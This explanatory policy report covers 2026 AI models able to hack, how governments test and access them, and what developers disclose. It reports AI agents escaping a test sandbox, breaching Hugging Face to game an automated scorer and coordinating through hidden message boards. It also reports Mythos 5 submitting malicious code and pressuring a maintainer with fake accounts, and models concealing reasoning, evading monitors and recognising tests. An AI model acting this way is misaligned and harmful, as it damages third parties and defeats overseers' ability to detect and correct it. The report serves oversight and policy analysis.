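# Government access to AI models that can hack: company disclosure, agency leverage and the limits of voluntary agreements

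## The models, the companies and the agencies

A cyber-capable model is an AI model that can find flaws in software, and often exploit them, at or near the level of a skilled specialist. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all build such models. These companies (developers, or labs) train the models privately, decide who may use them, and run them on computers that they own or license. The US government wants to know what the models can do and to use them, because they can help a spy agency break into a foreign network or help a hospital find flaws in its own. In 2026 the government got both information about the models and access to them largely through agreements with the companies. The limits of such agreements, and what officials can do when a company refuses, became practical questions that year.

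### From reading code to a working attack

All large programs contain mistakes. Most are harmless, but some, called vulnerabilities, let an outsider make the program do things its makers never intended. An exploit is code or input that takes advantage of a vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's developers do not yet know about, so no fix exists.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to look for zero-days. They put a program and its source code in a sealed-off computing environment with no internet connection and gave the model a short prompt that essentially asked it to find a security flaw. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be and ran the program to check, adding debugging code when needed. It then either reported finding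 nothing or produced a bug report with steps to reproduce the problem and a proof-of-concept exploit. The researchers ran many copies at once, each on a different file, starting with the files the model had ranked as most likely to contain flaws. A final copy then judged whether each reported bug was real and serious.

A 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, illustrates the reasoning involved. OpenBSD keeps a list of the stretches of data that it has sent and the other machine has not yet acknowledged. When a new acknowledgement arrived, the code checked that the end of the acknowledged range was plausible but did not check the start. This was harmless by itself. But Mythos Preview found that if a single acknowledgement both deleted the only entry on the list and triggered the addition of a new one, the system would write to an invalid memory address and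 crash. For both to happen, the start of the range had to test as being before one point in the data and after a later one. This was possible because OpenBSD compared positions by subtracting 32-bit numbers, and a start about 2^31 away from the real data made the subtraction overflow, so that both comparisons came out true. An attacker could use this to crash any OpenBSD machine that answers over TCP, the internet's standard connection protocol. The thousand runs that found the bug and several dozen other findings cost under $20,000 in total.

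To go from crashing a program to controlling the machine, an attacker usually has to get round further protections and may have to combine several flaws. Mythos Preview succeeded in some cases and failed in others. It wrote an exploit for the file-sharing server in FreeBSD, another operating system, that gave full control of the machine to someone with no login. It also found a memory flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps cloud customers apart on shared hardware, but could not build a working exploit from it. When the model succeeded, the user needed little skill. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked for an exploit overnight and had a complete one in the morning.

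Anthropic did not train the model specifically to do any of this. Carlini and colleagues attribute the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at patching flaws. A developer probably could not keep one skill and drop the other, since a bug report with a working demonstration helps both maintainers who want to repair the flaw and attackers who want to exploit it. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues explain in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (2026) that a published patch also helps attackers find the flaw it fixes, and that many machines go without the patch for a while.

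People disagree about whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to come out ahead eventually, though they accept that attackers could benefit first if labs release models carelessly. Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was more pessimistic in September, arguing that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. When Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported that view, software makers had been issuing patches at record rates and nobody had seen a matching rise in attacks. Two months later, Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported that the NCSC had seen an increase in AI-assisted attacks since September, all of them on familiar kinds of weakness.

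### The April tests

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and results from that month, some of them Anthropic's own, changed how officials thought about such models. Carlini and colleagues gave the model a set of vulnerabilities in Firefox's JavaScript engine that Mozilla had already patched. Mythos Preview produced working exploits from them 181 times, while Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, had done so twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic also reported thousands of zero-days in widely used software. Outsiders could not easily check this claim because over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched and Anthropic withheld the details.

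The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body within the government's science and technology department, ran an outside evaluation of Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of test. In a capture-the-flag task, the model has to break into a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of AISI's expert-level tasks. No model had completed any task at that level before April 2025. The other test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

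The simulated network was an easier target than most real ones because it had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems once someone had given it access to the network, but AISI could not say whether the model could also attack well-defended systems. The model failed on Cooling Tower, a range (a simulated network for practising attacks) built around industrial equipment, where it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part. But its performance was still improving when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes, so it would probably have got further with a higher limit.

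Neither Anthropic nor AISI is an arm of the US government, which is worth bearing in mind when American officials cite these results.

Some people thought the alarm was overdone. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) relays their argument that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was on a par with Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. That is a good argument against treating Anthropic's model as unique, but not for relaxing, since it means that at least two companies had the capability. Models also kept improving. By mid-May a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, as Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. AISI also tracks the length of the cyber tasks that the best models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks would take a human.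 In February it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its estimate of 8 months the previous November. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then both beat the faster trend.

### Where the current models stand

By December AISI had built a harder range than The Last Ones, called Zero Energy, with the American security company SpecterOps. It imitates a firm doing sensitive research, with separate corporate, management and research domains and automated protection on its machines. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from AISI's cyber team, describes it as having no intentionally planted way in. The models started with a network connection but no login for the company's systems, and had to recover the scrambled password of the research domain's administrator. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI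 models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. Its runs typically took longer than the five hours in that headline. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

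This range also had limitations, which Zorz lists. AISI ran the models without the safeguards (refusal training, filters and monitoring) that normally stop them from helping with attacks. No human or AI security team responded to the intrusion. One important Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The network was also small and had none of the cloud services that most organisations use. Even so, the models found their own way through a network that specialists had designed to resist attack, which is well beyond what Mythos Preview had shown in April. The NCSC, which had helped to review the range's design, titled its response *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

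There are no equivalent figures yet for the other two companies, and AISI says only that it expects to test other labs' models. Google reports that its Gemini 4 Carbon scored 88.2% on SEC-bench Pro, a benchmark of vulnerability tasks, and it is offering the model to vetted defenders first (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model*). Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, is better at discovering vulnerabilities than its predecessor and less likely to break out of its test environment (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). A government-run attack simulation, a company's benchmark score and a company's description of an improvement are not comparable, so they cannot show which model is the most dangerous.

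### Closed and open-weight models

A trained model is a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. Anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run the model.

The developer of a closed model keeps the model file. Customers send requests over the internet to servers that the developer controls or licenses, so the developer can filter, record or refuse any request, or cut the customer off. If the developer licenses a copy to run elsewhere, such as on a cloud provider's machines, it also relies on the licence terms to control its use.

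Anthropic's products show how finely a company can control access. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. The public gets Fable 5, with a weaker model answering questions that touch on certain dangerous topics. A small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers gets Mythos 5, for which Anthropic has lifted some of those safeguards. The November versions work the same way, and organisations apply to Anthropic for Mythos. A customer can therefore be using the most capable model without its hacking ability until Anthropic changes a setting. Testers also depend on the company's permission. AISI could run OpenAI's closed models without safeguards only because OpenAI allowed it.

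The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can download the model, run it privately and retrain it to remove its safeguards. Nobody can recall the copies. Martin reported that the NCSC attributed much of the autumn's rise in attacks to hacking tools combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell access to closed models to people the developer never approved, but a developer that discovers a reseller can close its account.

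### The agencies

The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Pentagon, intercepts foreign communications for intelligence and protects the government's military and classified systems. An unknown software flaw is valuable for both purposes, but the NSA can no longer use a flaw for spying after helping to fix it. Cyber Command, the military command that conducts operations in computer networks, works closely with the NSA, and one officer has traditionally led both.

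The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps civilian agencies and operators of services such as power and water defend themselves, and has no spying role.

The Commerce Department houses two bodies with very different powers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which became CAISSI in autumn 2026, tests AI models, and developers take part voluntarily. The Bureau of Industry and Security runs export controls, which are legally binding. It can notify a single company by letter that a named item now needs an export licence.

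The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director advises the president and coordinates cyber policy between agencies. The Treasury oversees the security of the financial sector, where a successful attack on one bank or payment system could quickly hurt others.

### Who needs whom

The government depends on the companies both to learn about these models and to use them. It did not build the models, and most of what it knows about an unreleased one comes from the developer or from tests the developer permits. An agency needs the developer's consent to start using a closed model and to keep using it.

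The companies need the government for other things. The Pentagon is a large customer that can take its business elsewhere. It can also formally designate a company a supply-chain risk, which bars or restricts the company's defence work on security grounds. Companies that sell abroad need the Commerce Department not to block their sales. They also need the government's goodwill. A developer that may want a contract or a licence next year has a reason to agree to a request this year, even if no law requires it to.

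These pressures run through the main events of 2026:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late February | The Pentagon moves to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and gives selected partners access |
| April | AISI reports that Mythos Preview has completed a simulated 32-step network attack |
| 13 May | AISI reports that a newer version has completed both of its ranges |
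| 2 June | Executive Order 14409 creates a voluntary government review of models before release |
| 9 June | Anthropic launches Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for a small group |
| June | Commerce Department export controls lead to the shutdown of a frontier model |
| June | The Five Eyes intelligence alliance warns that AI could transform cyber operations within months |
| Early August | The government finalises the unpublished framework for the voluntary review |
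| 21 September | The NCSC's Dave Chismon warns that AI currently favours attackers |
| Autumn | CAISI becomes CAISSI |
| Late October | Google begins offering Gemini 4 Carbon to vetted defenders |
| 9 November | Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| 24 November | The NCSC reports a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September |
| 1 December | AISI reports that two OpenAI models have solved Zero Energy |

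## What companies tell the government, and what it can check

Officials learn about an unreleased model when its developer briefs them, publishes a document, lets them run tests or reports an incident, or when an outsider warns them. It matters who controls the evidence. In a briefing the company controls all of it, but a victim who calls the FBI can hand over logs the company has never seen.

### Briefings

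Developers show new models to officials around the time of launch. Soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI demonstrated GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for vetted security specialists, to about 50 federal cyber defenders at an event in Washington. OpenAI also began briefing state governments and the other Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK), according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product*. By then OpenAI had been offering the model to vetted customers for a week, and it vetted government applicants the same way as everyone else.

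Officials were therefore in much the same position as any other customer at a product demonstration. The company chooses the tasks and sets up the model. A model that breaks into a practice system in front of 50 specialists has shown that it can do so. But the audience does not see which tasks the model fails, how it behaves when it runs for days without supervision, or what a stronger model still in training can do. Officials can ask about these things, but they have to rely on the company's answers.

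### System cards and risk reports

Developers publish a system card with a new model to describe the tests they ran and the results. In a risk report, a developer makes a broader argument about how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe and explains what it does to prevent one. Officials read the same text as the public unless the developer gives them more, and they cannot repeat the tests without access to the model.

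Developers report more bad news in these documents than one might expect. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it disclosed that the model was "less monitorable" and showed signs of concealing its reasoning when it detected that it was being watched, as Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) noted in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. But a developer can only publish what its tests find. After Mythos 5 attacked real systems during a test, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had given no warning of such serious misbehaviour, although its system cards had described milder forms.

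The best check on a risk report so far comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic had argued that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models acting in ways their developers did not intend) was low. In *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR (2026) thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk.

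Anthropic also showed METR examples that it left out of the public version. These led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A company can have good reasons to withhold such examples, since they may show how to get past a monitor. But an official who read only the public version would have overestimated how good the monitoring was.

System cards also come with releases, so a model that stays inside the company may never get one. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. The decision is good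 evidence that OpenAI takes its test results seriously. It is weaker evidence about the system as a whole, because the tests and standards were OpenAI's own, and a company with looser standards could have gone ahead.

### Testing agreements with CAISI

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, can run its own tests on some models, which makes its agreements with developers the strongest of the voluntary channels. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first ones in August 2024. CAISI has since renegotiated both to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as well. By that date it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs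 Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is CAISI's parent body.)

Developers often give CAISI versions of a model with the safeguards reduced or removed. This lets testers measure what the model can do, including tasks it would refuse for an ordinary customer. Experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, whose members include the NSA and the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where an agency can presumably use tasks it would not want to show the developer.

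The administration did not disclose the terms of its agreements with the companies, as DeepLearning.AI's *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* noted in May. It is unclear whether CAISI can ask for a particular model, how early it can do so, and what a developer has to do about a bad result. NIST describes testing models before public release and after deployment, but does not mention any right to examine a model during training or one that the company uses only internally. The word "frequently" also suggests that developers do not always remove the safeguards.

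Open-weight models are easier for CAISI to examine because it needs nobody's permission. NIST's list of recent work includes CAISI's assessments of several Chinese ones, among them DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. The government can therefore check a foreign rival's models more freely than its own suppliers' closed models. The centre, now CAISSI (the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence), also has staff who report informally to the White House, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

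### The hacking incidents of 2026

Organisations can't report an incident until they notice it. In the cases that came to light from July 2026 on, those responsible for the models or the tests took between a few days and about seven months to notice.

The most serious case began when OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws, in an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. It ran the test with reduced safeguards on agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the break-in to a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, played a smaller part.

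OpenAI had several chances to catch this earlier. In late May an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission, and saw one using an improvised message board where agents left notes for one another. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop, according to OpenAI's technical report. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed an internal server. OpenAI opened a security incident, rebuilt the server and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, but its response leaders did not understand that the agents had been working together. The agents were back on the internet the next day and inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July.

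Hugging Face noticed the break-in first, and announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent system had attacked it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July another alert led OpenAI's staff to their own agents, and on 20 July they found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had saved. Hugging Face confirmed that an attacker had taken those credentials. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, eight days after the break-in ended and about eight weeks after its staff first saw something odd.

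Hugging Face had already reported the attack to the FBI when OpenAI alerted it, according to CTech's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face*, which carried reporting by Reuters. OpenAI said the reporting contained "several inaccuracies" but would not specify them. If the reported sequence is right, federal investigators first heard about the attack from a company that could not tell them who was behind it. OpenAI's account of its initial response describes contacts with Hugging Face and the maker of the compromised server software, but does not mention a federal agency. President Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, had received a briefing by 23 July, a White House official told Reuters (*White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'*, 2026). Altman was due to meet White House, Treasury and Commerce officials the following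 week.

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 23 July it began to review 141,006 test runs, and by the next day it had found three incidents in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. The earliest dated from April, so Anthropic had missed it for about three months. The two victims that Anthropic could reach had not noticed either. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the incidents to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm whose test environments it was using. The models had an internet connection although their instructions said they had none. Anthropic notified Irregular and the victims on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The account does not mention telling any government agency.

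That account was wrong in two ways. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic's staff found a fourth incident in transcripts that the first search had left out. It dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. A much wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity. Anthropic also revised its July view that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, which it had based on the models writing that they believed they were in a simulation. It later concluded that Mythos 5 had explained away strong evidence that the internet was real and had been reckless in pursuing its task. Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based on what the model said it believed.

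The third case happened inside a government body, Britain's AISI, which was testing seven models on two cyber challenges between 25 and 28 July. It had deliberately left internet access on and switched off some safety filters. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported that AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst one, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI knows of no harm.

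Here the officials knew at once because they were running the test. AISI promptly brought in the NCSC, the code-hosting site GitHub, the models' developers and CAISI, according to a passage of its report quoted in Schneier's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). It published its findings on 4 August, a week after noticing the problem. So CAISI heard about dangerous behaviour by two American models from a British agency. But AISI had been no better than the companies at watching its agents as they worked. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported that AISI was only now adding real-time monitoring, and that it had checked about 40,000 old transcripts for anything else it might have missed.

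Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) mentions that Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during tests before release. The US testing centre has since published recommended practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation. The question of when companies should tell officials came up before these cases. After Anthropic reported an AI-run espionage campaign that took place in mid-September 2025, Senators Hassan and Ernst wrote to ask when it had notified the Office of the National Cyber Director.

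### Warnings from outside

Victims, researchers and rival companies can also warn the government, using evidence the developer has not selected. Hugging Face published its own investigation on 29 July, with lines of code and evidence from its systems. OpenAI's report, published four weeks later, was almost all text (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Researchers then found that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had used an abandoned German website to communicate for weeks, leaving nearly 20,000 posts. Blumenthal cited this as a sign that the operation was broader than OpenAI had acknowledged, and asked how the company had failed to notice it.

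Outsiders, though, see only what a model does to their own systems, and may miss even that, as Anthropic's victims did. Hugging Face recognised that its attacker was an AI agent but could not tell whose it was. When a model misbehaves without leaving the developer's network, outsiders cannot see it at all. On 19 July, for example, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of the company's own research clusters, which the public knows because OpenAI chose to report it.

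### Models that recognise tests

System cards, risk reports and CAISI's evaluations all rely on tests, which are informative only if the model behaves in them roughly as it would in real use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real tasks of some kind but never when it recognises that it is being tested, and it recognises nine tests out of ten. Testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 1%. If the next version recognises every test, they will measure zero, although the model is just as likely to misbehave in real use.

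A model that recognises a test is less of a problem when the test measures hacking ability than when it measures conduct. If a model takes over a practice network, it has the skill to do so, whether or not it recognised the test. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model could have recognised the test and held back. A government tester can therefore be fairly confident about the least a model can do, but much less confident about the most it can do or how it will behave.

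The problem seems to be growing. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the model showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Such evasion makes the first problem harder to detect, because reading a model's reasoning is one of the main ways to find out whether it knows it is being tested.

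Another complication from the summer's incidents is that a model may behave worse when it thinks, or says it thinks, that nothing around it is real. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation while it attacked real systems. Anthropic reran parts of that episode with the evidence changed. Clearer evidence that the systems were real made the model more willing to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the incident because it wrongly concluded from that reasoning that the environment was simulated.

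Anthropic then built a simulated version of the scenario and tested its newer models in it. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, against roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Some of that drop is probably real progress, but the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the figures imply for real systems. AISI (2026) had the same difficulty when it replayed its own incident for *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were in a test. Someone who sees only the lower attack rate cannot tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

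A tester can learn more by reading a model's full reasoning, rerunning a transcript with altered evidence and examining the model's internal activity than by seeing only a score. Anthropic used all three methods and still described its evidence about Mythos 5's internal state as weak. CAISI will know less than Anthropic did if it has only a few weeks with a model or sees only its answers.

### Candour and control

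Companies disclose a great deal, including things they could probably have kept quiet. Anthropic looked for incidents that no victim had reported to it, published what it found within a week and released a transcript of the worst one. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the raw reasoning. METR called this "an excellent precedent for independent investigation".

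The companies have reasons to be open. A developer that wants banks, hospitals and spy agencies to rely on its models needs them to believe what it says about the risks. Developers also want help, and at the Washington demonstration OpenAI told officials it hoped to set up channels for sharing threat intelligence. Both companies have called for a way to slow development of the most advanced models, and Anthropic thinks slowing the whole field would require coordination between government and industry. Frank accounts of things going wrong support their case. One company's disclosure can also lead to another's. Anthropic began its search because of OpenAI's announcement.

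But the companies decide how much of the evidence others see. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Forlini. That period included the attack on Hugging Face but not the warning signs of May and June, the decision to let the run continue on 27 June, or the takeover of OpenAI's own cluster on 19 July. OpenAI covered these in its own report, but readers have to rely on the company's account. OpenAI also left out the prompt its researchers gave the agents, which would help outsiders judge how far the instructions encouraged the behaviour.

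Even within that week, the outside reviewers, METR and Redwood, found that the agents that attacked Hugging Face were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting answers obtained by cheating. Press accounts had commonly described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers, but the agents had already worked out how to produce them. The difference matters to an official deciding how worried to be, because a model that breaks into a company to hide its cheating is a different problem from one that looks for answers where it shouldn't.

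Members of Congress who asked OpenAI for information learned how little they could demand. Senator Josh Hawley complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" from its report, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). When Representative Greg Casar asked for the agents' logs, OpenAI referred him to material it had already published. OpenAI may well have good reason not to publish some of what it left out, since full logs of a successful break-in would help attackers, but it could still have shown the logs to officials in confidence. Alabama's attorney general instead sent the company a subpoena, which it cannot simply decline to answer.

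Anthropic's later agreement with METR offers much more than the terms OpenAI set. METR gets transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The work runs for an initial eight weeks, which the two sides can extend. But Anthropic agreed to these terms voluntarily, and nothing obliges it to offer them again after the next incident.

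The two views of the companies are compatible. The record since July suggests that developers usually admit bad incidents once they know about them, but are more selective about sharing the evidence. For a government that wants early warning, the bigger problem is that the developers often did not know. OpenAI's security leaders did not understand in early July what their agents were doing, and Anthropic did not know in April that it had anything to report. An official with a right to see every alert at OpenAI would have received the one of 27 June, but would still have had to recognize its significance, which the company's on-call staff did not.

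## Who is given access, and how the NSA came to use Mythos

An official who wants to use a closed model has to get onto the developer's access list. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both kept such lists for models they thought were too good at hacking to give to everyone. The companies had different ideas at first about who should get access, but their rules were fairly similar by the autumn.

### Glasswing and Trusted Access for Cyber

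Anthropic's list, called Project Glasswing, began in April with organisations that secure widely used software. Most of these organisations used Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own systems. Axios reported that around 40 organisations had access and that Anthropic had named only 12 of them. At least two were part of the federal government. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) later put the initial group at roughly 50, so the two figures probably describe the same group.

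Anthropic wanted to give these organisations a head start. It expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards, and hoped the most important software would be more secure by then. The model could save defenders a lot of time. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders* (2026) reports that one analyst at Booz Allen, a government contractor, used Mythos Preview to review eight systems in 12 days. Booz Allen says a larger team would otherwise have needed several months.

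OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, was open to far more people. It started in February with automated identity checks, and in April OpenAI added higher levels for users willing to prove more about themselves, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. TestingCatalog reported that the programme was growing to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Its main attraction was GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that OpenAI had trained to refuse less security work. It could, for instance, help an analyst look for flaws in a compiled program without the source code.

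OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* describes the three levels of access that existed by June. Anyone could use GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards. Verified defenders got the same model with safeguards that interfered less with their work, and OpenAI thought this was enough for most of them. A smaller group that carried out authorised break-in tests could apply for GPT-5.5-Cyber, which required stronger checks. OpenAI considers who the applicant is, what they want to do, how risky it is and how much it would help security more widely. Approved users can't pass their access on to customers. A contract with OpenAI does not guarantee approval, even for a government department.

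The two approaches suit different problems. When a flaw is in an operating system, it helps most to give the model to the maker, because one fix protects everyone who installs it. But a local water utility may have set up its own network badly, and no software vendor would discover that. Axios reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, used water utilities as an example when he defended the wider approach to officials in Washington. The drawback of that approach is that OpenAI has many more accounts to watch and more applicants who might be lying.

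### The dispute over 70 more organisations

In late April Anthropic planned to give Mythos Preview to roughly 70 more companies, bringing the total to about 120 organisations. The White House told Anthropic it opposed the plan. The *Wall Street Journal* first reported this and an unnamed administration official confirmed it to Bloomberg, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic declined to comment.

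The administration objected because it worried that someone would misuse the model and that Anthropic did not have enough computing capacity to serve 120 organisations without making the model less useful to the government. The president's AI adviser David Sacks and other officials believed that Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. Anthropic had signed new deals with Amazon, Google and Broadcom, but the extra capacity would take time to arrive. When chips are scarce, each new customer can mean slower or fewer answers for existing customers, which included the NSA.

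The security objection would apply to any model this capable. The capacity objection is about the government's interests as a customer, which conflicted with those of the 70 companies. The companies would have to wait longer to search their own systems so that federal agencies could use the model more. Putting the NSA first may be justified, since it protects military networks, but that is a separate argument from keeping a dangerous tool away from attackers. Outsiders can't tell from anonymous briefings which objection mattered more.

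Anthropic seems to have waited to expand Glasswing, since it still described its existing partners as the initial 50 or so when it expanded the program on 2 June. It added about 150 partners, more than twice as many as the White House had opposed in April. Several outlets mistakenly reported 150 as the new total, but *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (Tolomia, 2026) gave the correct total of roughly 200.

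The White House's reasons for changing its mind are only partly clear. Anthropic wrote that the expansion followed several weeks of close collaboration with the US government, existing partners, the security industry and maintainers of open-source software. This suggests that officials helped to shape the new list, or at least stopped objecting to it. But this is Anthropic's own account, and "collaboration" could mean anything from choosing the names to being told them in advance.

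The make-up of the new group may have helped. It included suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications, and Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. Each partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model. The group covered more than 15 countries, and Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* relays a *Financial Times* list of 14 of them, all friendly to the United States.

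The shortage of computing capacity had probably eased too. A week later Anthropic began selling Fable 5 to the general public at less than half the price of Mythos Preview, which it would have been unlikely to do if it still lacked the chips to serve 120 organisations.

### CISA's lack of access and an early breach

Two sources told Axios that CISA, the civilian cyber-defence agency, did not have Mythos Preview in April, although the NSA did. CISA and Anthropic declined to comment. Anthropic had briefed CISA on the model's capabilities, and CAISI was reportedly testing it. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other officials were trying to negotiate wider access for civilian agencies, and the Treasury was also negotiating.

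CISA's own troubles may have been part of the reason, though Axios could not establish this. The agency had lost more than a third of its staff, and the president had proposed cutting its budget by as much as $707 million. Its acting director, Nick Andersen, had just told Congress that its resources were "more limited than I would like". A power company worried about AI-driven attacks would often turn first to CISA, which had no experience using Mythos, the model that had caused the worry. The NSA did have that experience, but its work also includes breaking into networks.

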